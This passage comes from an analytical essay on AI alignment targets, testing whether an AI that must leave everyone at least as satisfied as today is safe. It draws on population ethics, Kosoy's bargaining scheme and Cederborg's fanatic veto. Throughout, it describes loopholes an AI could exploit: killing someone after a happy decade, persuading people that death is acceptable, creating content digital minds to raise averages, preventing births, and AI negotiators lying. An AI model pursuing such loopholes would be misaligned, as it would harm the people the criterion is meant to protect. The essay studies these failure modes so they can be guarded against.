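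Another option is to rank death below every possible level of satisfaction. Killing anyone, including Hana, would then fail the criterion. But the AI also couldn't help Hana die, no matter how carefully she had thought about it before asking, and every natural death would count as a failure.

The designer could instead use each person's own view of death. Kosoy's bargaining scheme, which measures outcomes against everyone dying, guarantees each person an outcome that is no worse than death by their own standards. A satisfaction floor that ranked death as each person does would protect Chi if she prefers her present life to death, and would let Hana decide for herself. But if the AI wrongly concludes that Chi would rather die, nobody can correct the mistake after her death. The AI would also have a reason to persuade people that death isn't so bad.

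Adding up satisfaction over a person's remaining years avoids giving death a score of its own. If Chi has forty years left at a satisfaction level of 2, her total is 80, and killing her tomorrow would reduce it to almost nothing. But ten years at 8 also add up to 80, so the AI could make Chi very happy for a decade and then kill her. To rule this out, the designer would also have to apply the floor at every moment, which again requires a score for the moments after her death.

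### Natural deaths and the end of the list

If death ranks below every level of satisfaction and the baseline is a fixed date, even an AI that never kills anyone fails as soon as one of the people counted dies of old age. With a no-AI baseline, that death isn't a failure if the person would have died by then anyway.

The no-AI baseline also stops protecting each person at the age when they would have died without the AI. Suppose Frank would die at 86 without the AI, but its treatment would keep him alive until 90. From 86 onwards, the comparison is with a world in which he is already dead, so anything the AI does to him in those four years meets his floor as long as it is no worse than death. It could let him live in considerable misery, or stop the treatment because someone else needed the bed. A designer could give Frank a new floor for the extra years, but would have to base it on a world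 in which the AI had already acted.

Very few people live beyond 110, so unless medicine improves greatly, a fixed list will protect almost nobody a little over a century from now. The AI could then treat the great-grandchildren of Ana, Ben and Chi however V recommended.

If medicine does improve, the people on the list could live much longer, but this creates another problem. Parfit imagines people discovering a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Some philosophers hold that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. By that principle, this ending is no worse than a future full of happy descendants, because people who never exist can't be worse off. An AI that offered everyone such a life would also meet the criterion for the fixed list, unless some people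 on it cared enough about having descendants to be less satisfied than they are today.

Another option is to add new people to the list, say when they turn 18, and use their satisfaction on that day as their floor. But if Chi's daughter grew up in the same servitude as her mother, her satisfaction might be 2 on her eighteenth birthday, and her guarantee would be only 2 for life. Since low floors are easier to meet, an AI that expected to add her to the list would have a reason not to help her before she turned 18.

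### People who have no level today

The floor applies to people only once they are on the list. Someone not yet born has no satisfaction today, so s_i(b) is undefined. A no-AI baseline has a similar problem. A designer might try to forecast how satisfied a child born in 2050 would be without the AI, but that child would probably not exist without it.

In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit describes a woman who wants to become pregnant but has a temporary illness. Any child she conceives now will have a handicap, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a child without one. She doesn't wait. Her son can't truly say later that he would have been healthy if she had waited, because a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. As long as his life is worth living, she hasn't made him worse off by not waiting.

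Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it applies to whole populations as well as single children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. Large policies affect when people have children and with whom, so they gradually change who is born. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim they would have been born without railways and cars. A powerful AI would presumably disrupt daily life at least as much. Within a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it, so a no-AI floor would cover hardly anyone.

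Some future children will exist either way. Parfit describes a second woman who plans to conceive in a few months and needs treatment now to prevent a handicap in her child. The treatment doesn't change when she conceives, so she will have the same child whether or not she accepts it. Refusing would make that child worse off. But if a designer protects only people who will exist *whatever* anyone does, the child gets no protection, because the woman could also decide not to have a child. The rule has to cover everyone who exists in both outcomes the AI is comparing.

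Even that rule gives no weight to the distant future. In Parfit's depletion case, a community can use up its natural resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse afterwards. To apply a floor to this choice, suppose that everyone alive today has a satisfaction level of 5 and that conserving resources would lower it slightly.

| | People alive today | People alive in 300 years |
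|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 5.2 | 2 |
| Conserve | 4.9 | 7 |

Depletion passes, because it makes no one on the list less satisfied. The people who will be at 2 have no complaint under a no-AI baseline either, because different people would have lived under conservation. Conservation fails, because everyone on the list loses a tenth of a point. A strict floor therefore overlooks the later generations and also forbids the AI to help them at even a very small loss to the people on the list.

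The problem is more serious when a life is not worth living. Suppose the AI causes the birth of a girl, Noor, who has an untreatable, painful illness and is at −3 on the scale where 0 is neutral. Hana is also at −3, but the criterion forbids the AI from making her worse off. Noor has no level today and would not exist without the AI, so no floor applies to her. The AI could create a million people like her and still satisfy the criterion.

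The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to the non-identity problem. Some philosophers accept that choices like depletion are not wrong. Many others give up the principle that what is bad must be bad for someone, and judge choices by the total well-being of whoever lives. A third group argues that an action can harm or wrong a person without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

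A designer who takes the last of these approaches could set a common threshold for newcomers. With a threshold at neutral, Noor would fail, but the people living with depletion would pass if a life at 2 is worth living. A higher threshold would protect them better, but it would also affect births that the AI has nothing to do with. If Chi wants a baby who would probably start life at 3 and the threshold is 5, the AI's easiest way to meet the threshold is to prevent Chi from conceiving. Any minimum for newcomers gives an AI a reason to control who has children, unless it applies only to people the AI brings into existence. If the AI influences medicine, work and dating, it would be hard to say which people those are.

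### Comparing places instead of people

Another repair ignores who people are. *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* discusses an "anonymous" version of Pareto optimality, which allows people to swap places before outcomes are compared. A floor could similarly have the AI compare the worst-off person in the outcome with the worst-off person today, then the next worst-off in each, and so on. Depletion would then fail the test if it left the worst-off people in 300 years worse off than the worst-off people today.

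The transfer of Ana's land would pass an anonymous floor. It leaves Ana at 7, Ben at 8 and Chi at 6, so the levels from highest to lowest are 8, 7 and 6, compared with 8, 5 and 2 today. Each level is at least as high as the one in the same position today, even though Ana has lost a point. An anonymous floor therefore removes Ana's veto, but it no longer guarantees anything to any particular person. It also allows an AI to replace all three people with strangers at 10.

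When the number of people changes, some places in one outcome have no counterpart in the other. Singer suggested comparing only as many people as exist in both outcomes, and Parfit takes this to mean the best-off people in the larger population. If the smaller population has two members, the AI would compare their average with that of the two best-off members of the larger one. Singer was writing about population policy, not killing, but the rule would not protect Chi, because today's two best-off people average 6.5 and Ana and Ben would also average 6.5 after her death.

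Parfit shows that the rule also produces contradictory rankings. The table adds numbers to his example, in which each population is twice as large as the previous one.

| Population | Levels | Average of best two | Average of best four | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | 6 | – | 6 |
| B | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | four at 5.5, four at 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

B is better than A because B's best two people average 7, while A's two average 6. C is better than B because C's best four average 5.5, while B's four average 5. But C is worse than A, because C's best two average 5.5, while A's two average 6. An AI that applied the rule to each step separately could therefore go from A to B and then to C, although it couldn't go directly from A to C. Average satisfaction across the whole population would fall from 6 to 3.5.

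Singer also considered comparing every option with the smallest population that could exist whatever anyone decided. Parfit replies that this minimum grows whenever a generation has more children than it needed to, so the same decline happens more slowly. The minimum stops growing only if we assume that people could have no children at all, but then it is zero and there is nobody to compare.

### Whether creating someone can be a gain

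A floor that ignores people who don't exist yet fits Narveson's view. In a slogan that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he is in favour of "making people happy" but "neutral" about "making happy people". He thinks there is a moral reason to do something only if it will make somebody more or less happy. Being born doesn't make a child happier, because there was no earlier time when the child was less happy.

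The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones. Narveson calls this preference a matter of taste. He says that thinking morality demands the larger universe is like thinking that a duty to keep promises requires people to make as many promises as they can.

Narveson doesn't extend this neutrality to misery. If a couple can predict that any child of theirs will be miserable, he thinks they have a duty not to have one, because once the child exists, they have inflicted suffering on someone. The fixed-list reading agrees with him that an AI has no reason to create happy people, but it also gives the AI no reason to avoid creating Noor.

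Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, rejects neutrality about creating happy people. He thinks that creating someone who will live a wonderful life does something incredibly significant and worthwhile for them. He says that how to weigh this against other considerations is a further and more complicated question. A designer who agrees with him can include newcomers' happiness in V without changing the floor. The floor would still take priority, so the AI couldn't lower Ana's satisfaction by a tenth of a point to make a billion wonderful lives possible.

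That priority can also be an advantage. If V is the total amount of satisfaction, an AI may prefer an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one in which everyone lives very well. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the original people are part of the larger population and their lives get much worse, which a fixed list forbids. But the list still allows the AI to add billions of lives that are barely worth living, as long as none of the original people loses anything.

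The philosopher Christoph Fehige went further than Narveson in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* summarises his view: an unfulfilled preference is bad, but a fulfilled one is no better than no preference. Suppose Leo would have a thousand equally strong preferences, and 999 would be fulfilled. On this view, the fulfilled ones add nothing and the unfulfilled one counts as −1, so it would be slightly better if Leo never existed.

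That may seem a harsh verdict on a very successful life. Knutsson (2024) quotes Fehige's answer, which compares a person to a barrel filled with water to the rim. Taking out one glass leaves it only slightly less full, but nothing could make it fuller than full. Likewise, Leo's life is only slightly worse than the best possible result, no frustration. An empty world also has no frustration, so Fehige concludes that "nothing can be better than an empty world".

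The safest policy for an AI would then be to create nobody. If a newcomer's floor is the value of not existing, only people whose every wish comes true can meet it, and there are no such people. Killing people who already exist would frustrate their wish to go on living, so the view doesn't straightforwardly favour it. But it might still favour killing them if their deaths prevented enough frustration later, which is the old objection to negative utilitarianism. If the list of people were also fixed, the AI would have to leave today's people alive while it prevented births. Many of them want children or want humanity to continue, so preventing births could put them below their floors if satisfaction is measured by preference fulfilment.

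Knutsson accepts Fehige's conclusion. He thinks the best population size is zero and that a theory is no worse for implying that having children is wrong. Johann Frick thinks it is a serious objection to a theory if it forces people to accept that view, since most find it implausible. Knutsson replies that unpopularity is hardly an argument. He may be right about ethics, but unpopularity matters more for a safety condition whose appeal depends partly on nearly everyone being able to accept it.

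Fehige's view also implies some odd choices between populations. Suppose an AI must create either a million people like Leo, each with one minor disappointment worth −1, or one person whose torment is worth −1,000. If frustrations add up, the million people total −1,000,000, and the AI should create the tormented person. To avoid this, a defender could hold that no number of small frustrations outweighs one severe one. Knutsson favours theories that rule out making some people miserable so that others can be happy, but this choice is between many small frustrations and a severe one.

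### Leaving newcomers to the people alive today

Kosoy avoids most of these questions by giving future people no direct standing. The bargaining counts only the preferences of people living when the AI launches, and anyone who comes later counts only to the extent that those people care about them. Kosoy's reasons are that an AI can reliably identify and learn from people who exist but not people who don't, and that a project needs the support of existing people to launch an AI at all. Kosoy argues that future people have nothing to worry about if existing people want them to do well.

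Most objections in the online discussion of this proposal concern the limits of that reassurance. One critic pointed out that treating future people well might include giving them a say. Suppose 90% of today's people want to admit each new generation to the bargaining on equal terms, while the other 10% insist on keeping their share of power. With repeated bargaining, the 90% would keep dividing their share among more people, and the 10% would come to dominate. Kosoy replied that a single round of bargaining would settle the outcome permanently, and that letting the 10% keep a tenth of the power forever was acceptable in exchange for their support. The critic then dropped the worry about repeated rounds, but a single permanent settlement still excludes everyone born later from the bargaining.

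Another objection to private utopias is that Ivo could create a crowd of low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy's rules would allow this, although they would prevent him from simulating Ana without her consent, so he couldn't punish a copy of her for heresy. Kosoy concedes that creating such a crowd could be bad but still prefers it to an AI killing everyone, and calls private utopias an easily imagined lower bound, not the ideal.

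Ivo's creations would depend entirely on the sympathy of people like Ana. If she minded how he treated them and he didn't care much about treating them that way, bargaining would improve their lives, because it removes things that others find unpalatable and the owner hardly values. If domination is what he wants, the bargain may not improve their lives. Kosoy also expects that most people don't care much about what happens far away. That makes it easier for very different utopias to coexist, but it weakens the claim that future people have nothing to worry about.

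People on the list may also stop being separate individuals. If technology allows minds to merge, today's people could become parts of larger minds, and the critic suggested that many people's ideal future might look like this. Kosoy answers that, whatever happens later, Joe remains a participant and the parts of Joe never become participants. That doesn't settle what to measure for a satisfaction floor. If Ana makes ten copies of herself, the designer still has to decide whether every copy inherits her floor of 8, only one does, or their average must reach 8.

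Another participant, who took utilitarianism seriously without being a utilitarian, worried that private utopias might use resources so inefficiently that a utilitarian would find them hardly better than human extinction. Kosoy was not persuaded, because almost nobody is a utilitarian. A defender of the floor can give the same answer, because the floor was never meant to describe the best future.

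### Minds designed to be satisfied

Ivo's creations could also be content with their position. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that software minds, if they can have well-being, might get far more of it from the same resources than humans do. Designers could copy them quickly, run them cheaply and give them preferences that are easy to fulfil.

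Such minds would make the whoever-exists reading even easier to exploit. If 97 digital minds at 10 join Ana, Ben and Chi, average satisfaction rises from 5 to 9.85. The AI could then reduce all three humans' satisfaction to 0, and the average would still be 9.7. If the designer relies on reported satisfaction, the new minds may not need to feel anything, since a program can answer "10". Fehige's view removes this incentive to create minds, because on that view creating a preference and then fulfilling it adds no value.

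Individual floors for today's humans would prevent their ruin but wouldn't help the digital minds. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds that enjoy their work need help. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen defends creating robots that want to serve people. He argues that if a robot sincerely wants to do laundry, doing laundry is good for it, and its makers overrode no earlier wishes. The non-identity problem strengthens this defence, since a robot with different desires would arguably have been a different robot. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

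The dispute resembles the one about adaptive preferences, but without an important safeguard. When an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a designer can check the outcome against what Bob wanted beforehand. This check isn't possible for a mind built to be content with servitude, because it had no preferences before it was built.

Adding digital minds to the list would give them floors, but it would also create problems. Each mind would have a veto, as Ana does. A company could protect itself from regulation by creating a single mind that became less satisfied whenever anyone regulated the company. And if a willing servant starts at 10, its floor is 10. If setting it free would leave it at 9 because it would miss its work, the AI would have to keep it in service, even though a freed servant could choose its own aims.

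## Whether any action can satisfy everyone's floor

A floor gives a veto to a digital mind and to every person on the list. With more than eight billion vetoes, there may be nothing an AI is allowed to do. How likely this is depends on what the floor measures. If it measures felt satisfaction, an AI that lowers someone's satisfaction in one way can usually raise it in another. But if it measures preference fulfilment, people can fall below the floor because of what happens to someone else, and a few of them may refuse any compensation.

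### Two people who block everything

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that for a large group of people, nothing a powerful AI does is a Pareto improvement, including doing nothing. Suppose the group includes Ana and Ivo, who considers her a heretic and believes that anyone as powerful as an AI has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the fate of the world, whatever it offers him. Ana therefore falls below her floor if the AI punishes her, and Ivo falls below his if it doesn't.

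An AI that does nothing normally meets a no-AI floor, but here it fails because it has also spared Ana. Davidad's proposal lets a lottery winner choose among Pareto improvements, and in this case there would be none to choose from.

Two fanatics who disagree about who is a heretic could block even more. If each objects to any improvement in the lives of people they consider heretics, and everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them, then the AI can't help anyone without leaving a fanatic less satisfied than today.

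Cederborg thinks that Ivo's morality consists of common attitudes. Many people believe that a firefighter who comes across a burning building has a duty to act, many think badly of anyone who gets along with the wicked, and many care, for its own sake, who holds power. Economists can call a policy a Pareto improvement without considering people like Ivo because he can't veto economic policy, but a floor on preference fulfilment gives him a veto.

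### Whether fanatics have a price

A commenter replied to Cederborg online that compensation can overcome most hostility. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. A heretic's satisfaction is the number of cakes they have, minus any torture they suffer. The fanatic's is the number of cakes he has, plus the torture of heretics, minus the new cakes heretics receive. If he gets eleven new cakes and each heretic gets one, each heretic's satisfaction rises by 1 and his rises by 11 − 9 = 2. The fanatic gets more than half the new cakes because of his hostility, which the commenter admitted wasn't especially fair, but nobody is worse off. Fanatics and heretics already trade in much this way.

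Cederborg answered that Ivo takes morality too seriously to drop his objection in exchange for something else. They then discussed whether anyone would still think like Ivo after enough reflection, since coherent extrapolated volition is based on people's considered wishes. The commenter pointed out that heretics go unpunished today, and that heresy may mean nothing to people who know how the universe works.

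The commenter put the chance that people like Ivo leave no Pareto improvement at 20%, and gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely. There was a 20% chance that their views wouldn't survive reflection. There was a 50% chance that some improvements wouldn't offend them, such as creating an AI that is unable to punish and so has no duty to. And there was an 80% chance that perfectly informed negotiators would find some ingenious way out. (The commenter called these numbers imprecise. If the three were independent, they would leave a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, not 20%.)

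Cederborg disputed all three. Reflection would have to change everyone like Ivo, not just most of them, and learning new facts need not change what someone values most. Creating an AI that can't punish Ana is another way of sparing her. And if one person demands something that another refuses, even a cleverer negotiator can't find terms that both will accept.

The commenter accepted that the argument works for a baseline without superintelligence and suggested a different one, in which the AI exists but does nothing. Ivo can't complain about the AI's existence if it also exists in the baseline. Cederborg then imagined a second fanatic, who doesn't consider an AI an agent if it never acts. He tolerates an idle AI, but if it does anything other than punish heretics, he believes an unethical ruler controls the world. With this baseline, the AI can always meet everyone's floor by doing nothing,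 but that may be the only way.

The logic holds, so the remaining question is whether anyone is as uncompromising as Ivo. The commenter cited a figure that over 20% of people would take a punch to ensure that someone they dislike receives two. This suggests that hostility is common, but also that people would often accept something in exchange for giving it up. Someone like Ivo would have to refuse every offer, even after reflection. Very few people would, but there may well be some among eight billion, and a strict floor doesn't allow anyone to overrule them.

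Ivo would find it much harder to block actions if the floor were on felt satisfaction. The AI could improve the rest of his life until he felt as content as before, or let him believe that it had punished Ana. Preference fulfilment rules out the deception because Ivo wants Ana to be punished, not just to believe that she has been. Its dependence on what actually happens protected the deceived artist, whose family secretly despised him, but it also gives Ivo his veto.

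### Meddling and rivalry

People can block harmless acts without being fanatics. In his 1970 article *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen imagines two men, one of them a prude, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Prude's ranking | Other man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | best | worst |
| The prude reads it | middle | best |
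| The other man reads it | worst | middle |

The prude would rather read the book himself than expose the other man to it, and the other man would most enjoy making the prude read it. Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. If the alternative is that no one reads it, the prude would leave it unread and the other man would read it. The best outcome is then that the other man reads it, and the worst is that the prude does. Yet both men would rather the prude read it than the other man. Sen concluded that no rule can always respect both a minimal personal freedom and the preferences that everyone shares.

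If the floor is set on preference fulfilment, what the AI may do depends on who is reading the book today. If nobody is, the AI can't give the other man the novel to read in his own home, because the prude falls below his floor when either man reads it. If the other man is already reading it, the AI may give it to the prude instead, because both men prefer that. The floor protects people's opinions about how others should live as firmly as their preferences about their own lives.

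Wants for relative status also conflict. Suppose each person's satisfaction is their income divided by the average income. The levels of n people always sum to n, so nobody's can rise unless someone else's falls. If Ana earns 80, Ben 50 and Chi 20, their levels are 1.6, 1 and 0.4. Doubling Chi's income alone would raise her level to 0.71 but lower Ana's to 1.41 and Ben's to 0.88. Doubling all three incomes would meet the criterion, but it would leave every level unchanged, so nobody would be more satisfied.

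Most people presumably care about what they have and how it compares with what others have. Drexler suggests that an AI could make everyone richer while keeping them in the same order. Billionaires would stay at the top and build starships, while the world's poor would stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. This would meet Ana's floor if she wants to be richer than Chi, but not if she wants Chi to be poor enough to work for her. Greater wealth also can't let two people both come first in the same contest. In Kosoy's private utopias, everyone could rank highly among people the AI had created. But another participant in that discussion wasn't sure how such isolated worlds would work, since so much of life is competing for status.

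### Ignoring some preferences, or some people

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it gives no reason to help anyone act on ill will. If a designer applied this to the floor, Ivo's wish to see Ana suffer would no longer count, and neither would Ana's wish to keep power over Chi. Cederborg's commenter proposed a similar rule, under which people could still prefer that a neighbour stop cracking his knuckles, but not that he suffer.

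Cederborg replied that this doesn't remove Ivo's veto, because Ivo objects to an unethical AI whether or not he enjoys anyone's suffering. He also gave an example in which no one is hostile. Builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of an old temple to build a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. Two modern believers each think anyone with enough power has a sacred duty to rebuild a temple from those stones, but one means the older temple and the other the newer. The AI could easily grant either request on its own. If both would rather lose the stones in an accident than see a powerful AI use them wrongly, the AI can't satisfy both.

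Cederborg suggests giving people more control over preferences that concern them. The AI would count a preference about Ana only if it expressed concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. This would exclude Ivo's demand that she suffer and remove most of the prude's influence over what the other man reads, although the prude may insist that his only concern is the other man's welfare. It wouldn't settle the dispute over the temples, because that dispute isn't about any person. Cederborg considers such a rule necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

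These exclusions weaken the criterion's guarantee, because the AI would count Ivo as at least as satisfied as before even though he would disagree. That seems worth accepting to protect Ana, but the designer then has to decide which preferences deserve protection, something the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

A blunter fix is to exclude the people who make agreement impossible. Kosoy thought this might be needed if everyone took part in the bargaining. One critic thought it almost certainly would be, but saw no principled way to choose whom to exclude. Excluding either Ivo or Ana, for example, makes agreement possible again. The critic also expected unusual moral views to be more common among intelligent and creative people, so a filter might exclude careful thinkers along with fanatics. Cederborg warned that the filter would keep the fanatics whose agreement can only just be won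 with concessions, and that they would then dominate the outcome.

### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Kosoy also looked for a way to take hostility out of the negotiation without judging anyone's preferences. Under the original scheme, in which everyone dies if the bargaining fails, Kosoy expected that nobody could simulate Ana without her consent. Another participant asked why the bargain would protect her if a large group wanted to punish her and only she and a few others objected. In reply, Kosoy divided the bargaining into two stages.

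In the first stage, the AI replaces each person's utility function u_i with a modified one:

(D_i u_i)(x_i, x_−i, y) = max over x′ of u_i(x_i, x′, y).

Here x_i stands for everything person i experiences, x_−i for everything other people experience, and y for anything else people care about that nobody can observe directly. Because of the maximum, the AI calculates person i's utility as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as person i would like them, so person i gains nothing by bargaining over what others experience.

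In the second stage, people bargain again with their real utility functions. If they fail to agree, they get the result of the first stage.

Suppose Ivo's utility is his own comfort, from 0 to 10, plus 10 if Ana suffers. Ana's utility is her own comfort. In the first stage, the AI credits Ivo with the extra 10 whatever happens to Ana, so he bargains only over his own comfort. They might settle on 8 each. When the second stage begins, the AI removes the imaginary 10 points, and each has 8 to fall back on. Ivo can no longer make Ana suffer unless she agrees, but they can still make any trade they both want.

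The choice of bargaining rule matters for unpopular people. Under the Nash bargaining solution, if millions of people want to mistreat one infamous person, that person could end up only slightly better off than dead. Kosoy therefore prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain, as far as possible.

The scheme can leave people less satisfied than they are today, or than they would be without the AI. If Ivo would rather have no AI than one that spares Ana, the bargain leaves him worse off than having no AI. It can still go ahead because the alternative is that everyone dies, which Ivo may consider even worse.

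Ivo's objection to an unethical AI also isn't about what anyone experiences. It belongs to y, so it remains in the first stage. For outliers like Ivo, Kosoy suggested a stronger version that treats y as ideal too. A critic pointed out that the AI can't do this for everybody, because nobody would then influence y. Someone would again have to decide who counts as an outlier, and the outliers might include altruists who would rather let the bargaining fail than risk extreme suffering.

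The same critic raised a problem about simulated victims. Suppose Ivo wants to experience Ana's suffering in full detail, from the inside. His experiences would then contain a copy of Ana in agony. If he may choose his experiences freely, the first stage grants him the copy, and Ana can't undo that in the second stage. But if the copy counts as a participant, it gets what it wants, and Ivo may experience the opposite of what he asked for. In the critic's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler's suffering instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

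Kosoy hoped that a more advanced theory could put other people's minds off limits. Almost anything Ivo observed would then count as fulfilling his wish to observe Ana's suffering. But Kosoy acknowledged the theory still had serious problems. The critic also suspected that Ivo could get around the restriction by describing Ana indirectly, for instance by asking for strong evidence that the person suffering was really her.

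Dishonesty is a further difficulty. Kosoy proposed giving each person an AI lawyer to represent them, so that nobody would do badly just because they negotiate poorly. Another participant replied that the lawyers would have a reason to lie. If a lawyer says that a mediocre outcome is worse than death for its client, the others may offer something better. If many lawyers do this, sometimes no outcome will seem acceptable to everyone, and the bargaining will fail. Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory solution and listed several possible additions, including perfect lie detectors.

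### How far abundance helps

Drexler is optimistic because he thinks AI could produce so much that fighting over shares becomes pointless. In the table, two parties start with half a unit of resources each, and one of them takes 90% after the total has grown.

| Total | Party taking 90% | Other party | Smallest share that keeps the other party at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 33% |
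| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.05% |

With 50% growth, the greedy party leaves the other with less than a third of what it had, but with thousandfold growth, the other ends up with 200 times as much as before.

Growth also weakens the motive for greed. Drexler assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. When the total is 1.5, taking 90% instead of half raises a party's gain in satisfaction from ln 1.5 = 0.41 to ln 2.7 = 0.99. When the total is 1,000, it raises the gain only from 6.9 to 7.5. If trying to take 90% might start a conflict that leaves the party with no gain, the attempt is better than sharing equally only when the chance of conflict is below 59% for a total of 1.5, or below 8% for a total of 1,000.

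This is a good reason to expect that a very productive AI could keep everyone materially better off than today. It could also give Ana more than enough to make up for the land she would lose to Ben and Chi. But extra resources don't help when no compensation would be enough for someone, or when someone wants to be ahead of everyone else. They also protect the weaker party only if the stronger one can't use its 900 units to take the remaining 100. Drexler recognises this danger and hopes that AI will make truly defensive security systems possible.

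Drexler's standard is also weaker than the criterion. He looks for futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer, including the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. A future that 99.9% of people prefer would meet this standard but could still leave eight million people below their floors. The standard is reasonable for a political strategy, which needs broad support, but a constraint on an AI would also need a rule about who the exceptions may be. Without one, they are likely to be people like Chi, whose objections do the least harm to the powerful.

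### Expected and actual satisfaction

So far, the AI has known what each action would lead to. In practice it would have to act on probabilities, and a floor can then apply either to what people can expect or to what happens to them:

expected floor: E[s_i(x)] ≥ s_i(b) for every i

actual floor: s_i(x) ≥ s_i(b) for every i, in every outcome that could occur.

Suppose a new medicine has a 90% chance of raising Ben's satisfaction by 1 and a 10% chance of lowering it by 2. On average he gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the medicine meets a floor on his expected satisfaction, but it fails a floor on his actual satisfaction because he might end up less satisfied.

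Hardly any action would leave every person in a whole population at least as satisfied as today. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of making any given person worse off, and these chances are independent. Among eight billion people, about eight would end up worse off on average, and the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 3,000.

An expected floor permits much more, but it requires better information about each person. The AI has to know how large the changes in a person's satisfaction are, as well as whether they go up or down, which is all the original criterion depends on. If the medicine's side effect would lower Ben's satisfaction by 20 points instead of 2, he would lose 1.1 points on average, and the expected floor would rule out the medicine.

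A floor on expected satisfaction can also permit killing. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, discuss a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is considering an ambulance whose onboard AI prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian if more patients inside would die as a result. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, and the ambulance would save five patients and kill one pedestrian each year. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, each resident's annual risk of death falls by 4 in 10,000. Everyone's expected satisfaction rises, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance.

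The result depends largely on when the AI applies the floor. The purchase passes if the AI checks only once, when the town buys the ambulance. If it also checks before each manoeuvre, it has to brake, because the pedestrian in front of the ambulance now expects to die. Checking at every decision protects her, as long as the AI can't first build or buy a machine that is unable to stop.

### Harm that nobody can observe

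Under a no-AI baseline, a designer can't check afterwards whether the AI harmed a particular person, because nobody can observe that person's life without the AI. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect experiment can reveal little about individual harm. Suppose half of the users shown a website's old version click a button, and so do half of those shown the new one. The average effect is zero, but the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. If each user's response to each version is like a separate coin toss, a quarter of users are worse off.

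An experiment can still set limits on the share of people harmed. Let p₀ be the share who would be satisfied without the AI and p₁ the share who are satisfied with it. The share harmed is then at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. If p₀ and p₁ are both 50%, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Kallus proves that information about people narrows this range. Suppose a population has two equal groups. The satisfaction rate is 90% in one group and 10% in the other, both with and without the AI. At most 10% of each group can have been harmed, so the range for the whole population shrinks to 0–10%.

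To prove that the AI harmed nobody, a designer would need an upper limit of zero on the share of people harmed. That requires that, in every group, either nobody would have been satisfied without the AI or everybody is satisfied with it. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the limits apply even to an infinitely large experiment.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, therefore cap the risk of harm instead of trying to exclude it. Their method decides who should receive a treatment so that

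P(a new person ends up worse off than without the treatment) ≤ α,

where the designer chooses α. If the method makes decisions for m people, it harms at most mα of them on average.

The method uses data from an earlier experiment that assigned the treatment at random. It marks participants as possibly harmed if they received the treatment and did badly, or went without it and did well. It also scores everyone by how much the treatment seems to help people like them relative to the risk. For each new person, it counts the possibly harmed participants who scored at least as high and adds one. It recommends the treatment only if this total is at most α(n + 1), where n is the size of the comparison group. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but the method then does less good.

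Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A conversation counted as a success if the participant's belief score was below 50 afterwards, and as harmful if the participant would have scored below 50 after a neutral chat but didn't after the persuasive one. Giving all 667 people the persuasive conversation had an estimated harm rate of 3.9%. With α at 2.5%, the method chose 605 of them for it, and the estimated harm rate fell to just under 2.5%. The estimated success rate was 25.4%, compared with 27.4% if everyone had the persuasive conversation and 10.0% if nobody did.

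This is useful for a public health agency, but it does not provide a floor for everyone. Applied to eight billion people, a cap of 2.5% allows the expected number made worse off to be as high as 200 million. The cap applies to a person drawn at random, so the harm may fall mostly on one group. If α were set to zero, the method would treat nobody, because the extra one in the count prevents it from certifying a risk below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of people in the comparison group. To reduce the expected number harmed among eight billion people to one, a designer would need a comparison group of about eight billion.

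The guarantee also assumes that outcomes are either good or bad, that new people resemble the participants, and that treating one person doesn't affect another. The last assumption fails for much of what a powerful AI might do, including moving land from Ana to Chi.

### Paralysis

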